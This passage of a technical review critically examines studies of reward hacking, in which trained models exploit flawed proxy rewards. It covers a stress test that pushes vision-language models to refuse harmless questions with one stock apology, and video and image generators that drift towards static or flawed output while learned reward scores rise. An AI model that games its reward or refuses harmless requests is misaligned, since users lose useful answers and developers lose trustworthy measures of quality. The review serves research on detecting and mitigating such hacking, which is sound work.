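Yao and colleagues state that they changed only the verifier, but the results for the keyword verifier come from safety questions and those for the model-based verifier come from charts. Chart answers may be easier to check because charts have definite labels and numbers. The keyword verifier also has a separate penalty for unlisted words. Running both verifiers on both tasks would help separate the effect of the verifier from that of the task. The paper's limitations section lists chart reasoning as ongoing work, and the appendices describe the safety data in detail but not the chart data.

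A more serious problem with the 1.5-point improvement is that the judge may not have been independent of the rewards. The appendix on evaluation describes Qwen3-VL-235B as a judge used only after training, but according to the appendix on rewards, the same model also rated answers during training with the model-based check. The policy could have learned what this model accepts as grounded, and the final test would count that as less hacking. A judge from another model family, or people looking at the charts, could rule this out.

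The model-based check also makes refusal a safer choice. Refusals skip the check and receive zero, while an ungrounded answer loses a full point. On a harmless safety question, answering earns 1.25 more than refusing, but only 0.25 more if the answer is ungrounded, before counting overlap with the reference. A model that often misreads images would therefore gain little by answering.

### Three algorithms under an extreme reward

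The results so far all come from GRPO. In a separate stress test, Yao and colleagues compared it with RLOO and DAPO under a reward likely to cause collapse. An answer earns 5 points if it is exactly "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 point if it only contains "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 otherwise. Answers longer than 15 words lose half a point for every five extra words. The reward does not depend on the risk label, so a refusal earns as much on a harmless question as on a dangerous one.

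RLOO is short for REINFORCE leave-one-out. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, proposed it for language models as a simpler substitute for PPO, the standard but more expensive algorithm for learning from human feedback. For each of K sampled answers, it subtracts the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(R_i-\bar R\right)$$

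RLOO leaves each answer out of its own baseline, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Swift's *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)* shows in its second form that this only multiplies the usual difference from the group mean by a constant, which is 8/7 for eight answers. More importantly, RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, while GRPO does. RLOO also subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. GRPO also clips large updates, but this may not matter much, since Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average in their text experiments.

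The effect of the division is easy to see in groups where one answer differs from seven short, ordinary ones. The last two columns give the advantage of the odd one out:

| The one different answer | Its reward | GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact refusal phrase | 5 | +2.65 | +6.00 |
| Another short apology | 1 | +2.65 | +2.00 |
| An ordinary answer of 20 words | −1.5 | −2.65 | −0.50 |

With RLOO, finding the exact phrase has twelve times as much influence as writing five words too many, whereas with GRPO the two have equal influence. This could explain why, in Yao and colleagues' account, RLOO efficiently finds and reinforces a shortcut while GRPO dilutes it. They found GRPO the most resistant of the three algorithms throughout.

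RLOO was also the exception to the benefit of size. It worsened the answers to 79.5 per cent of harmless questions at 2 billion parameters and 86.1 per cent at 8 billion. This is inverse scaling in parameters, and the reward design offers a simple explanation. The proxy reward is highest when the model refuses everything with the same sentence, and the KL penalty does little to prevent this. If the model's probability of writing that sentence rises from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, the penalty at a coefficient of 0.04 is only about 0.28 points, while the reward is 6 points higher than for a short ordinary answer. A larger model that optimises the reward more effectively will therefore do more damage to harmless answers.

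In the main experiment, the rewards agreed with the true objective at least on whether to refuse, so a more capable model could get a higher reward by behaving better. The stress test removed that agreement on harmless questions. Whether size helps may depend on how much of the proxy reward a model can get by behaving well, but one reversal under one artificial reward is weak evidence for a general rule.

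The 6.6-point increase could also be partly chance. The stress test has 500 questions, some harmless and some risky. If half are harmless, the increase corresponds to about 17 questions, which is roughly at the edge of what sampling error could produce. Differences between training runs would add to the uncertainty.

The result also limits an earlier claim in RLOO's favour. Ahmadian and colleagues found it fairly robust to noise in the reward, more so than a method that trains only on the best-ranked answer. But noise raises or lowers rewards at random, and robustness to it offers little protection against a consistent error such as the bonus that the refusal phrase earns every time.

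DAPO improved substantially between 2 and 8 billion parameters, but it is doubtful that Yao and colleagues tested the full method. *DAPO* (2025) introduced it for mathematics in text as GRPO with four main changes:

1. A higher upper limit on updates, 0.28 instead of 0.2, lets rare answers become more likely faster.
2. Dynamic sampling replaces questions on which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong.
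3. The loss gives every token equal weight, instead of every answer.
4. Special treatment of overlong answers keeps cut-off text from distorting the reward.

The method also drops the KL penalty. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 30 points with plain GRPO and 50 with all the method's changes. Equal token weights accounted for one point of that gain and dynamic sampling for eight.

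Yao and colleagues list only two settings specific to DAPO, the "DAPO" loss type and a clipping range of 0.2. They trained with Swift, an open-source toolkit, and according to Swift's *DAPO*, the loss type only switches on equal token weights. DAPO's higher clipping limit and dynamic sampling have separate settings, which Yao and colleagues do not mention in their appendix. They write there that all other settings, including the KL penalty, match those for GRPO. The "DAPO" in this comparison therefore appears to be GRPO with a different way of averaging the loss over tokens.

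That one change can affect short refusals in two opposing ways. Suppose one of eight answers is a 10-token refusal and the other seven have 200 tokens each. GRPO gives the refusal an eighth of the total weight. With equal token weights it gets 10 out of 1,410, or 0.7 per cent, so the direct push towards the refusal is much weaker. But the push away from the seven long answers becomes slightly stronger, and the probability they lose could still go to refusals. The arithmetic does not show which effect is larger, or why a larger model would benefit.

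*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats GRPO and RLOO as closely related algorithms that differ mainly in the KL term and clipping, so a large gap in their resistance to hacking would matter to developers choosing between them. The DAPO comparison here probably changes fewer details of the algorithm than the name implies, and each of the other comparisons changes several at once. Adding division by the standard deviation to RLOO, and changing nothing else, would directly test the most likely cause of any gap.

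## Video generators trained against learned video reward models

Yao and colleagues used rewards from formulas and AI judges. Developers of video generators, which turn a text prompt into a clip, often use a reward model trained on human choices between videos instead. These generators produce video rather than text, so their failures are weak evidence of how well a model answers questions. But the reward model is usually a video-language model, and if it overlooks motion or relies on a few frames, the generator can earn reward for clips with flaws in the motion or in the other frames. Some methods also compute exactly how to change the generator's output to raise the score, which optimises against the reward model more directly than sampling and comparing answers does.

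Most current generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. If $x_0$ is a finished video and $x_1$ is noise, the states in between are

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

and the generator learns which way to move at each noise level t. Reward training then adjusts these moves so that the finished clip scores higher.

### VideoAlign's three scores

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, built the reward model that later papers call VideoAlign. They ran 16,000 prompts through 12 generators and paired videos that shared a prompt, which produced 182,000 pairs. For each pair, annotators chose the better video or declared a tie separately on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment (how well the video matches the prompt). The reward model has 2 billion parameters, samples two frames per second and gives a score for each of the three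 criteria.

Its training loss extends the Bradley-Terry model to ties. In the standard form of this extension, the probability that video A beats video B is

$$p(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta\, e^{r_B}}$$

with θ set to 5. Two videos with equal scores tie with a probability of two thirds, and a video needs a lead of about 3 to win 80 per cent of the time. Without this change, the reward model often gave clearly different scores to videos that annotators considered equal. On 26,500 new pairs, leaving out ties, VideoAlign agreed with annotators 75.7 per cent of the time on visual quality, 74.7 per cent on motion and 72.2 per cent on text alignment.

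The reward model produces the visual and motion scores before it processes the prompt. Liu and colleagues chose this order so that a video's visual score would not change with the prompt. As a side effect, the motion score can't reflect whether the prompt specified movement, so only the text-alignment score can penalise a still clip for leaving out the action.

To train a generator, developers combine the three scores into a weighted sum. Suppose the prompt is "A dog runs in and knocks over a tower of blocks", and the generator makes two clips. In the first, a sharply drawn dog stands beside the tower and barely moves. In the second, the dog runs in and knocks the tower down, but its legs blur. These invented scores are on roughly the scale that VideoAlign produces:

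| Clip | Visual | Motion | Text | Equal weights (1, 1, 1) | Text-focused (0.5, 0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly static, clean | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| Moving, some blur | −0.7 | −0.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.10 |

With equal weights, the static clip wins easily because a dog that hardly moves shows few motion errors. This can happen even if every score is correct. Halving the weights on visual and motion quality gives the second clip a narrow lead.

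### Failures seen with VideoAlign

Liu and colleagues report a failure with a similar pattern. They averaged the three scores to label pairs of videos, then tuned a generator with Flow-DPO, their version of DPO for this kind of model. Deriving the loss directly from DPO gives a penalty coefficient of $\beta(1-t)^2$, which almost disappears at high noise levels. At t = 0.9 it is 1 per cent of its full value. They compared this version with one that keeps β constant. The first three columns show how often VideoAlign preferred the tuned generator's video to the original's, and the last is a quality score from VBench, an automatic benchmark for generated video:

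| Generator | Visual (%) | Motion (%) | Text (%) | VBench quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 84.4 |
| Flow-DPO, varying penalty | 88.4 | 91.2 | 28.1 | 81.5 |
| Flow-DPO, constant penalty | 91.0 | 81.0 | 68.3 | 84.2 |

With the varying penalty, the generator won on visual and motion quality but followed the prompt less well. The same happened on a set of harder prompts, but text alignment stayed level on VBench's own prompts. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. However, text alignment is part of the reward, and the win rates all come from VideoAlign, so they show the generator improving on two parts of the proxy at the expense of another. The lower VBench score is the only evidence in the table from outside VideoAlign that the videos got worse.

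They also mention a more typical case, in which people found that video quality had dropped markedly while VideoAlign kept giving high scores. They give no figures for this case and do not describe the videos as static.

Zheng, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation*, trained a larger generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, against a frozen copy of VideoAlign using several variants of GRPO. They found that a KL penalty tended to improve the videos but lower the reward, and attributed this to reward hacking. Their evidence is thin, because under equal weights, adding a fixed penalty changed two independent image scores by less than 0.005, in both directions.

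Giving text alignment more weight, as in the invented example, had mixed results. With a KL penalty, all five runs had a higher total score under the text-focused weights than under equal ones. Without a penalty, three of four runs scored lower, and two of those scored below the untrained generator. Human evaluators preferred Zheng and colleagues' own method to each rival in 68 to 86 per cent of comparisons, but these comparisons did not include the untrained generator, so they don't show whether any of the training improved the videos.

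### Latent reward hacking

A generator works on latents, a compressed form of the video, and converting them into visible frames takes a lot of computation. A latent reward model avoids that conversion by scoring the noisy latents directly. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained one on preference pairs, froze it and optimised the 1.3-billion-parameter generator Wan2.1 against it. The predicted reward stayed high while the picture and the motion deteriorated, which they call "latent reward hacking".

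With only the reward to guide it, the generator made blurred videos by step 15 and grid patterns by step 24, and its output had collapsed by step 100. The decline was slower when Su and colleagues also kept training it on ordinary videos:

| Training step | Reward | Videos with clear motion (%) | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
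| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

Of the 72 test videos, the number with clear motion fell from 49 to 20. Subject consistency rose because an object that stays still looks the same in every frame. The generator drifted towards static clips while a learned reward went up, though the reward model was not VideoAlign.

Su and colleagues blame "distributional escape", meaning that the generator soon produces latents unlike any in the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues gave much the same explanation for text. In one run, the features of real and generated videos separated almost completely, with only 1.3 per cent of nearest neighbours coming from the other group. But escape can't be the only cause, because the reward model already gave generated videos a higher average score than real ones before training began, 0.666 against 0.551. Training then widened the gap from 0.115 to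 0.241.

### Updating the reward model with the generator

CoRe, the method they propose, keeps retraining the reward model on the generator's latest output. Each round has two stages:

1. The generator stays fixed while the part of the reward model that computes the score takes ten updates. Each update uses a new generated video, a preferred training video and a less preferred one, all for the same prompt.
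2. The reward model stays fixed while the generator takes one update.

Write $\ell$ for the reward model's score before conversion to a probability, $\hat x$ for the generated video, and $x^+$ and $x^-$ for the preferred and less preferred videos. The reward model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \log\big(1+e^{\ell(\hat x)-\ell(x^+)}\big) + 0.5\,\log\big(1+e^{\ell(x^-)-\ell(x^+)}\big)$$

The first term lowers the generated video's score relative to the preferred video's. By itself, this term would train the reward model to detect generated video, whatever its quality. The second term keeps the reward model ranking training videos by quality.

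The generator's loss has three parts. The reward part is $\max(0,\ \ell(x^+)-\ell(\hat x))$, so raising the generated video's score above the preferred video's does not reduce the loss further. The second part, a "kernel anchor", pulls the features of the generated video towards those of the preferred one. The third is the ordinary training loss on real videos.

If the preferred video scores 0.4 and the generated one scores 0.1, the reward term is 0.3. It falls to zero when the generated video also scores 0.4. An earlier version aimed for a fixed probability of 0.9, equivalent to a score of about 2.2. The reward model gave both preferred and generated videos a probability of around 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and the reward term kept pushing its scores up.

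The main ablation compares these choices. The last column averages six VBench measures, including the two shown:

| Training of Wan2.1-1.3B | Clear motion (%) | Imaging quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Frozen reward model, step 500 | 67.1 | 60.0 | 80.6 |
| Updated reward model, fixed target, step 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 83.6 |
| The same run, step 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
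| CoRe, step 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 84.1 |

Updating the reward model alone did not prevent hacking. With a fixed target, motion first increased and then almost disappeared, and the run ended with a lower average than with the frozen reward model. Changing the generator's loss seems to matter more. In runs from a shared starting point, 56.9 per cent of videos had clear motion with the fixed target and 69.4 per cent with the relative one. Adding the kernel anchor raised the share to between 81.9 and 84.7 per cent.

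CoRe may work partly by relying less on the reward. The reward part of the loss was zero on 44 per cent of generator updates, and its average fell from 0.33 to 0.04. Su and colleagues say that the kernel anchor makes the generator copy the camera and object motion of the paired training video, which is closer to imitation than to reward optimisation. The paper does not include a run with the anchor and no reward, which would show how much the updated reward model contributes.

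Some of the reported numbers also conflict. At step 500 with a frozen reward model, one table shows motion falling and imaging quality nearly unchanged, while another shows the reverse. A more serious conflict involves an appendix table described as covering every run. It omits the headline result of 84.1, and its two runs with CoRe's full loss average only about 81.0 and 81.4 on the six measures, no better than the untrained generator.

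In the headline result, imaging quality fell by 3.5 points under CoRe, nearly as much as in the frozen-reward run that Su and colleagues present as hacking. Subject consistency also fell by 3.5 points, and the average would have fallen too without the increase in motion. More motion is an improvement if the prompts call for it, but VBench's motion score does not measure whether the movement is the right one.

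On the full VBench benchmark, CoRe raised the total score from 83.96 to 84.92, just ahead of the best rival at 84.78. Su and colleagues collected no human ratings, so it is unclear whether viewers would notice the difference. Training took about two hours on four H100 processors. Each variant trained the generator for only 100 more steps from the shared starting point, whereas in a related test, motion under a frozen reward model took 850 steps to fall below 30 per cent. CoRe avoided an early collapse, but nobody has shown that it would stay stable over a long run or with a larger generator.

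### A reward model that looks twice

Besides changing what the reward model learns from, as CoRe does, researchers can change what it looks at. *CaC* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer generators often make brief, small mistakes, such as a leg that bends the wrong way for half a second. A reward model that processes the whole clip at once can easily miss them.

CaC (Concentrate and Concentrate) is built on Qwen3-VL-8B and works in two passes. It first checks the whole clip at four frames per second for anything that looks wrong and marks the time window. It then examines that window at eight frames per second, draws boxes around the faulty regions and makes the final decision. The reward is the probability of "normal" divided by the combined probability of "normal" and "abnormal".

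To train CaC, annotators marked the time, type and location of faults in generated videos. After supervised fine-tuning, CaC was trained with GRPO, using rewards for finding the right time window and bounding boxes as well as for reaching the right verdict. On 500 normal and 500 faulty videos, its verdict was right 81.7 per cent of the time, while the best other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 56.0 per cent.

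Without the intermediate-step reward for finding the right time window, CaC's accuracy dropped to 62.9 per cent, below the 67.4 per cent it reached with no reinforcement learning. A version retrained to do everything in one pass scored 73.4 per cent.

Wang and colleagues then used CaC to train the same 1.3-billion-parameter generator as in the CoRe experiments. They averaged its score with that of UnifiedReward, a general preference model, because a generator trained on CaC alone might learn to make dull videos with nothing in them to go wrong. Experts checked the results for faults:

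| Training of Wan2.1-1.3B | Videos with faults (%) | Videos with clear motion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 34.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 24.1 | 59.7 |
| UnifiedReward and CaC | 17.3 | 58.3 |

Of the paper's headline reduction of 11.7 points, 4.9 came from UnifiedReward alone and the other 6.8 from adding CaC. Motion hardly changed when CaC was added, so the generator did not avoid faults by producing videos with less movement. These expert ratings make the evidence for CaC stronger than the evidence for CoRe, although the experts counted the kind of fault that CaC had learned to detect and did not rate the videos as a whole. The untrained generator's motion score is half of what Su and colleagues measured, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

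The second pass doubles the time needed to compute the reward. But generating the videos takes more than eight times as long as scoring them, so total training time should rise by at most about 11%.

CaC has weaknesses that longer training might expose. It flags 27.6 per cent of normal videos as faulty, and if those false alarms mostly involve fast movement, the generator could learn to avoid such movement. CaC also skips its second pass if the first finds nothing, so a generator could learn to make faults too brief to show up at four frames per second. Wang and colleagues tested neither possibility.

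### Larger reward models

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, tested whether a larger reward model gives better results. Their reward model receives two images or videos made from the same prompt, one of them a reference, and the reward is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the new one is better. They built versions with 1 to 26 billion parameters and used each to train the same generators. Human evaluators judged how well the results matched the prompt:

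| Reward model | Seedream 3.0, images (score) | Seedance 1.0, text to video (%) | Seedance 1.0, image to video (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | – | – |
| 1B | 74.9 | +28 | +29 |
| 2B | 75.3 | +32 | +34 |
| 4B | 79.5 | +41 | +37 |
| 8B | 81.6 | +45 | +41 |
| 26B | 84.8 | +49 | +47 |

Each video score is the percentage of comparisons that the trained generator won against the version without reward training, minus the percentage it lost. A score of +49 could mean 60 wins, 29 ties and 11 losses in 100 comparisons. People judged the comparisons, and the scores rise with each increase in reward model size. This is good evidence that larger reward models are more useful for training video generators, and no evidence of inverse scaling with reward model size.

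For FLUX.1-dev, another image generator, increasing the reward model from 1 to 26 billion parameters added 2.9 points. The reward model's design also mattered. At 8 billion parameters, replacing an ordinary reward model with one that compares pairs of outputs added 2.2 points.

The evidence on reward hacking is weaker. Wu and colleagues treat the variance of the reward late in training as a sign of it. The variance soon shrank with small reward models, which they interpret as the generator settling on uniform, high-scoring outputs. It stayed high with the 26-billion-parameter model, and they conclude that large reward models resist hacking.

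Reward variance is a poor measure of hacking because it can shrink for harmless reasons. The reward is a probability, so if its mean is m, its variance can't exceed m(1 − m), which is 0.25 at a mean of 0.5 and 0.0475 at a mean of 0.95. Variance would be low for a generator that made excellent videos every time, and it could be high for one that had found several exploits. Larger reward models might also spread their scores more widely over the same videos. Scoring one fixed set of videos with every reward model would test this.

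Human ratings also make it less clear that small reward models were hacked. Even training against the 1-billion-parameter reward model made videos match their prompts better, so the true objective improved on that measure. The generator could still have exploited the reward at the expense of motion or appearance, but Wu and colleagues evaluated mainly text alignment and left motion and aesthetics to future work. They also don't plot how human ratings changed during training, so we can't tell whether a larger reward model delays the peak in true quality, as it did in Gao and colleagues' text experiments.

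One comparison varied the size of the generator. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter reward model to the 26-billion-parameter one added 3.2 points for Seedream 3.0 and 1.8 for a version about a fifth of its size. The larger generator gained more from a better reward, but the experiment did not test which generator would exploit a bad reward more.

### Why adding rewards together has limits

A common precaution is to combine several reward models, hoping the generator can't exploit all of them at once. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested this with still images in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro-1B with HPS alone, with GDino alone, and with both. HPS is a model of human preference, and GDino uses an object detector to check that the image contains the right objects. They also tried ORM, a language model tuned to judge whether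 the image matches the prompt.

Training on HPS made colours garish and content less accurate, and several measures collapsed after about 1,200 steps. Training on GDino or ORM led to simple scenes with the object in the middle and lower aesthetic scores. Training on HPS and GDino together gave steadier, more moderate improvements, but the images were still oversaturated. Under all four set-ups, the generator also produced distorted objects, duplicated limbs and merged bodies.

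To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with such defects, and checked which image every reward model preferred:

| Reward model | Prefers clean image | Tie | Prefers flawed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did little better than chance at scoring the clean image above the flawed one, and GDino and ORM usually gave both the same score. For the prompt "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", HPS gave the clean image 0.3293 and the flawed one 0.3362, while GDino gave both 0.4 and ORM gave both 1.0. Any sum of the three with positive weights is therefore higher for the flawed image. Combining rewards helps when one model detects flaws that another misses, but here all three missed the same kind of flaw.

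ArtifactReward, the proposed remedy for that blind spot, uses a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to check whether the image contains anything unrealistic. Software refined the model's prompt on about 200 labelled images. With ArtifactReward added to HPS and GDino, the realism score on the WISE benchmark rose from 0.48 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.60 to 0.52.

The same benchmark weakens the claim that the original rewards made images worse. The untrained generator scored only 0.36 for realism, and training raised that score under every reward, including HPS alone. The defects may have limited the improvement without cancelling it. The lesson is still useful for video because VideoAlign's three scores come from one small model, so they are even more likely to miss the same flaws than scores from three separate models.

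### Penalties written during training

ArtifactReward addresses a defect that researchers had already noticed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) present Dynalize, a method that finds defects automatically. Dynalize is for text only, but like CoRe, it tackles the problem that a policy changes during training while its reward model does not.

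Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their reward scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour and can add one new penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model then checks every response against the list. The reward becomes

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit j and 0 otherwise. Dynalize drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses trigger it.

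Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling replies and short stories, and measured true quality with separate benchmarks:

| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Late reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
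| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Training on the reward model alone gave higher reward but worse benchmark scores, the pattern Gao and colleagues described. The outputs became noticeably repetitive, with about 60 per cent of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" and almost every story containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Dynalize reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, since its final scores were also below its best ones.

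Under GRPO, a penalty works only while the responses in a group differ. If 12 of 16 responses begin with "Okay" and all 16 would otherwise score the same, the penalty puts those 12 responses 0.125 below the group average and the other four 0.375 above it. Dynalize therefore has to detect a habit before every response shows it.

Developers can read Dynalize's plain-language penalties and remove a bad one, but they can't inspect CoRe's corrections in the same way because these are changes to the weights of a scoring network. But CoRe updates its reward model before every generator step and doesn't need anyone to describe the fault. Such frequent updates could be important for latents, where Su and colleagues saw videos blur within 15 steps, which is only three of Dynalize's review cycles.

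Baldo and colleagues also retrained their reward model on the habits Dynalize had found. The policy still hacked the retrained model, and adding Dynalize still improved the results. This fits CoRe's ablation, in which a generator with a fixed target collapsed even though its reward model was constantly updated.

A video version of Dynalize would need a judge that can reliably tell whether a clip shows a given fault. A penalty for "the subject barely moves when the prompt describes an action" is easy to write, but general video models were right at most 56 per cent of the time on CaC's test for faults. A specialised judge such as CaC might do better, though the generator could learn to exploit that judge's mistakes too.
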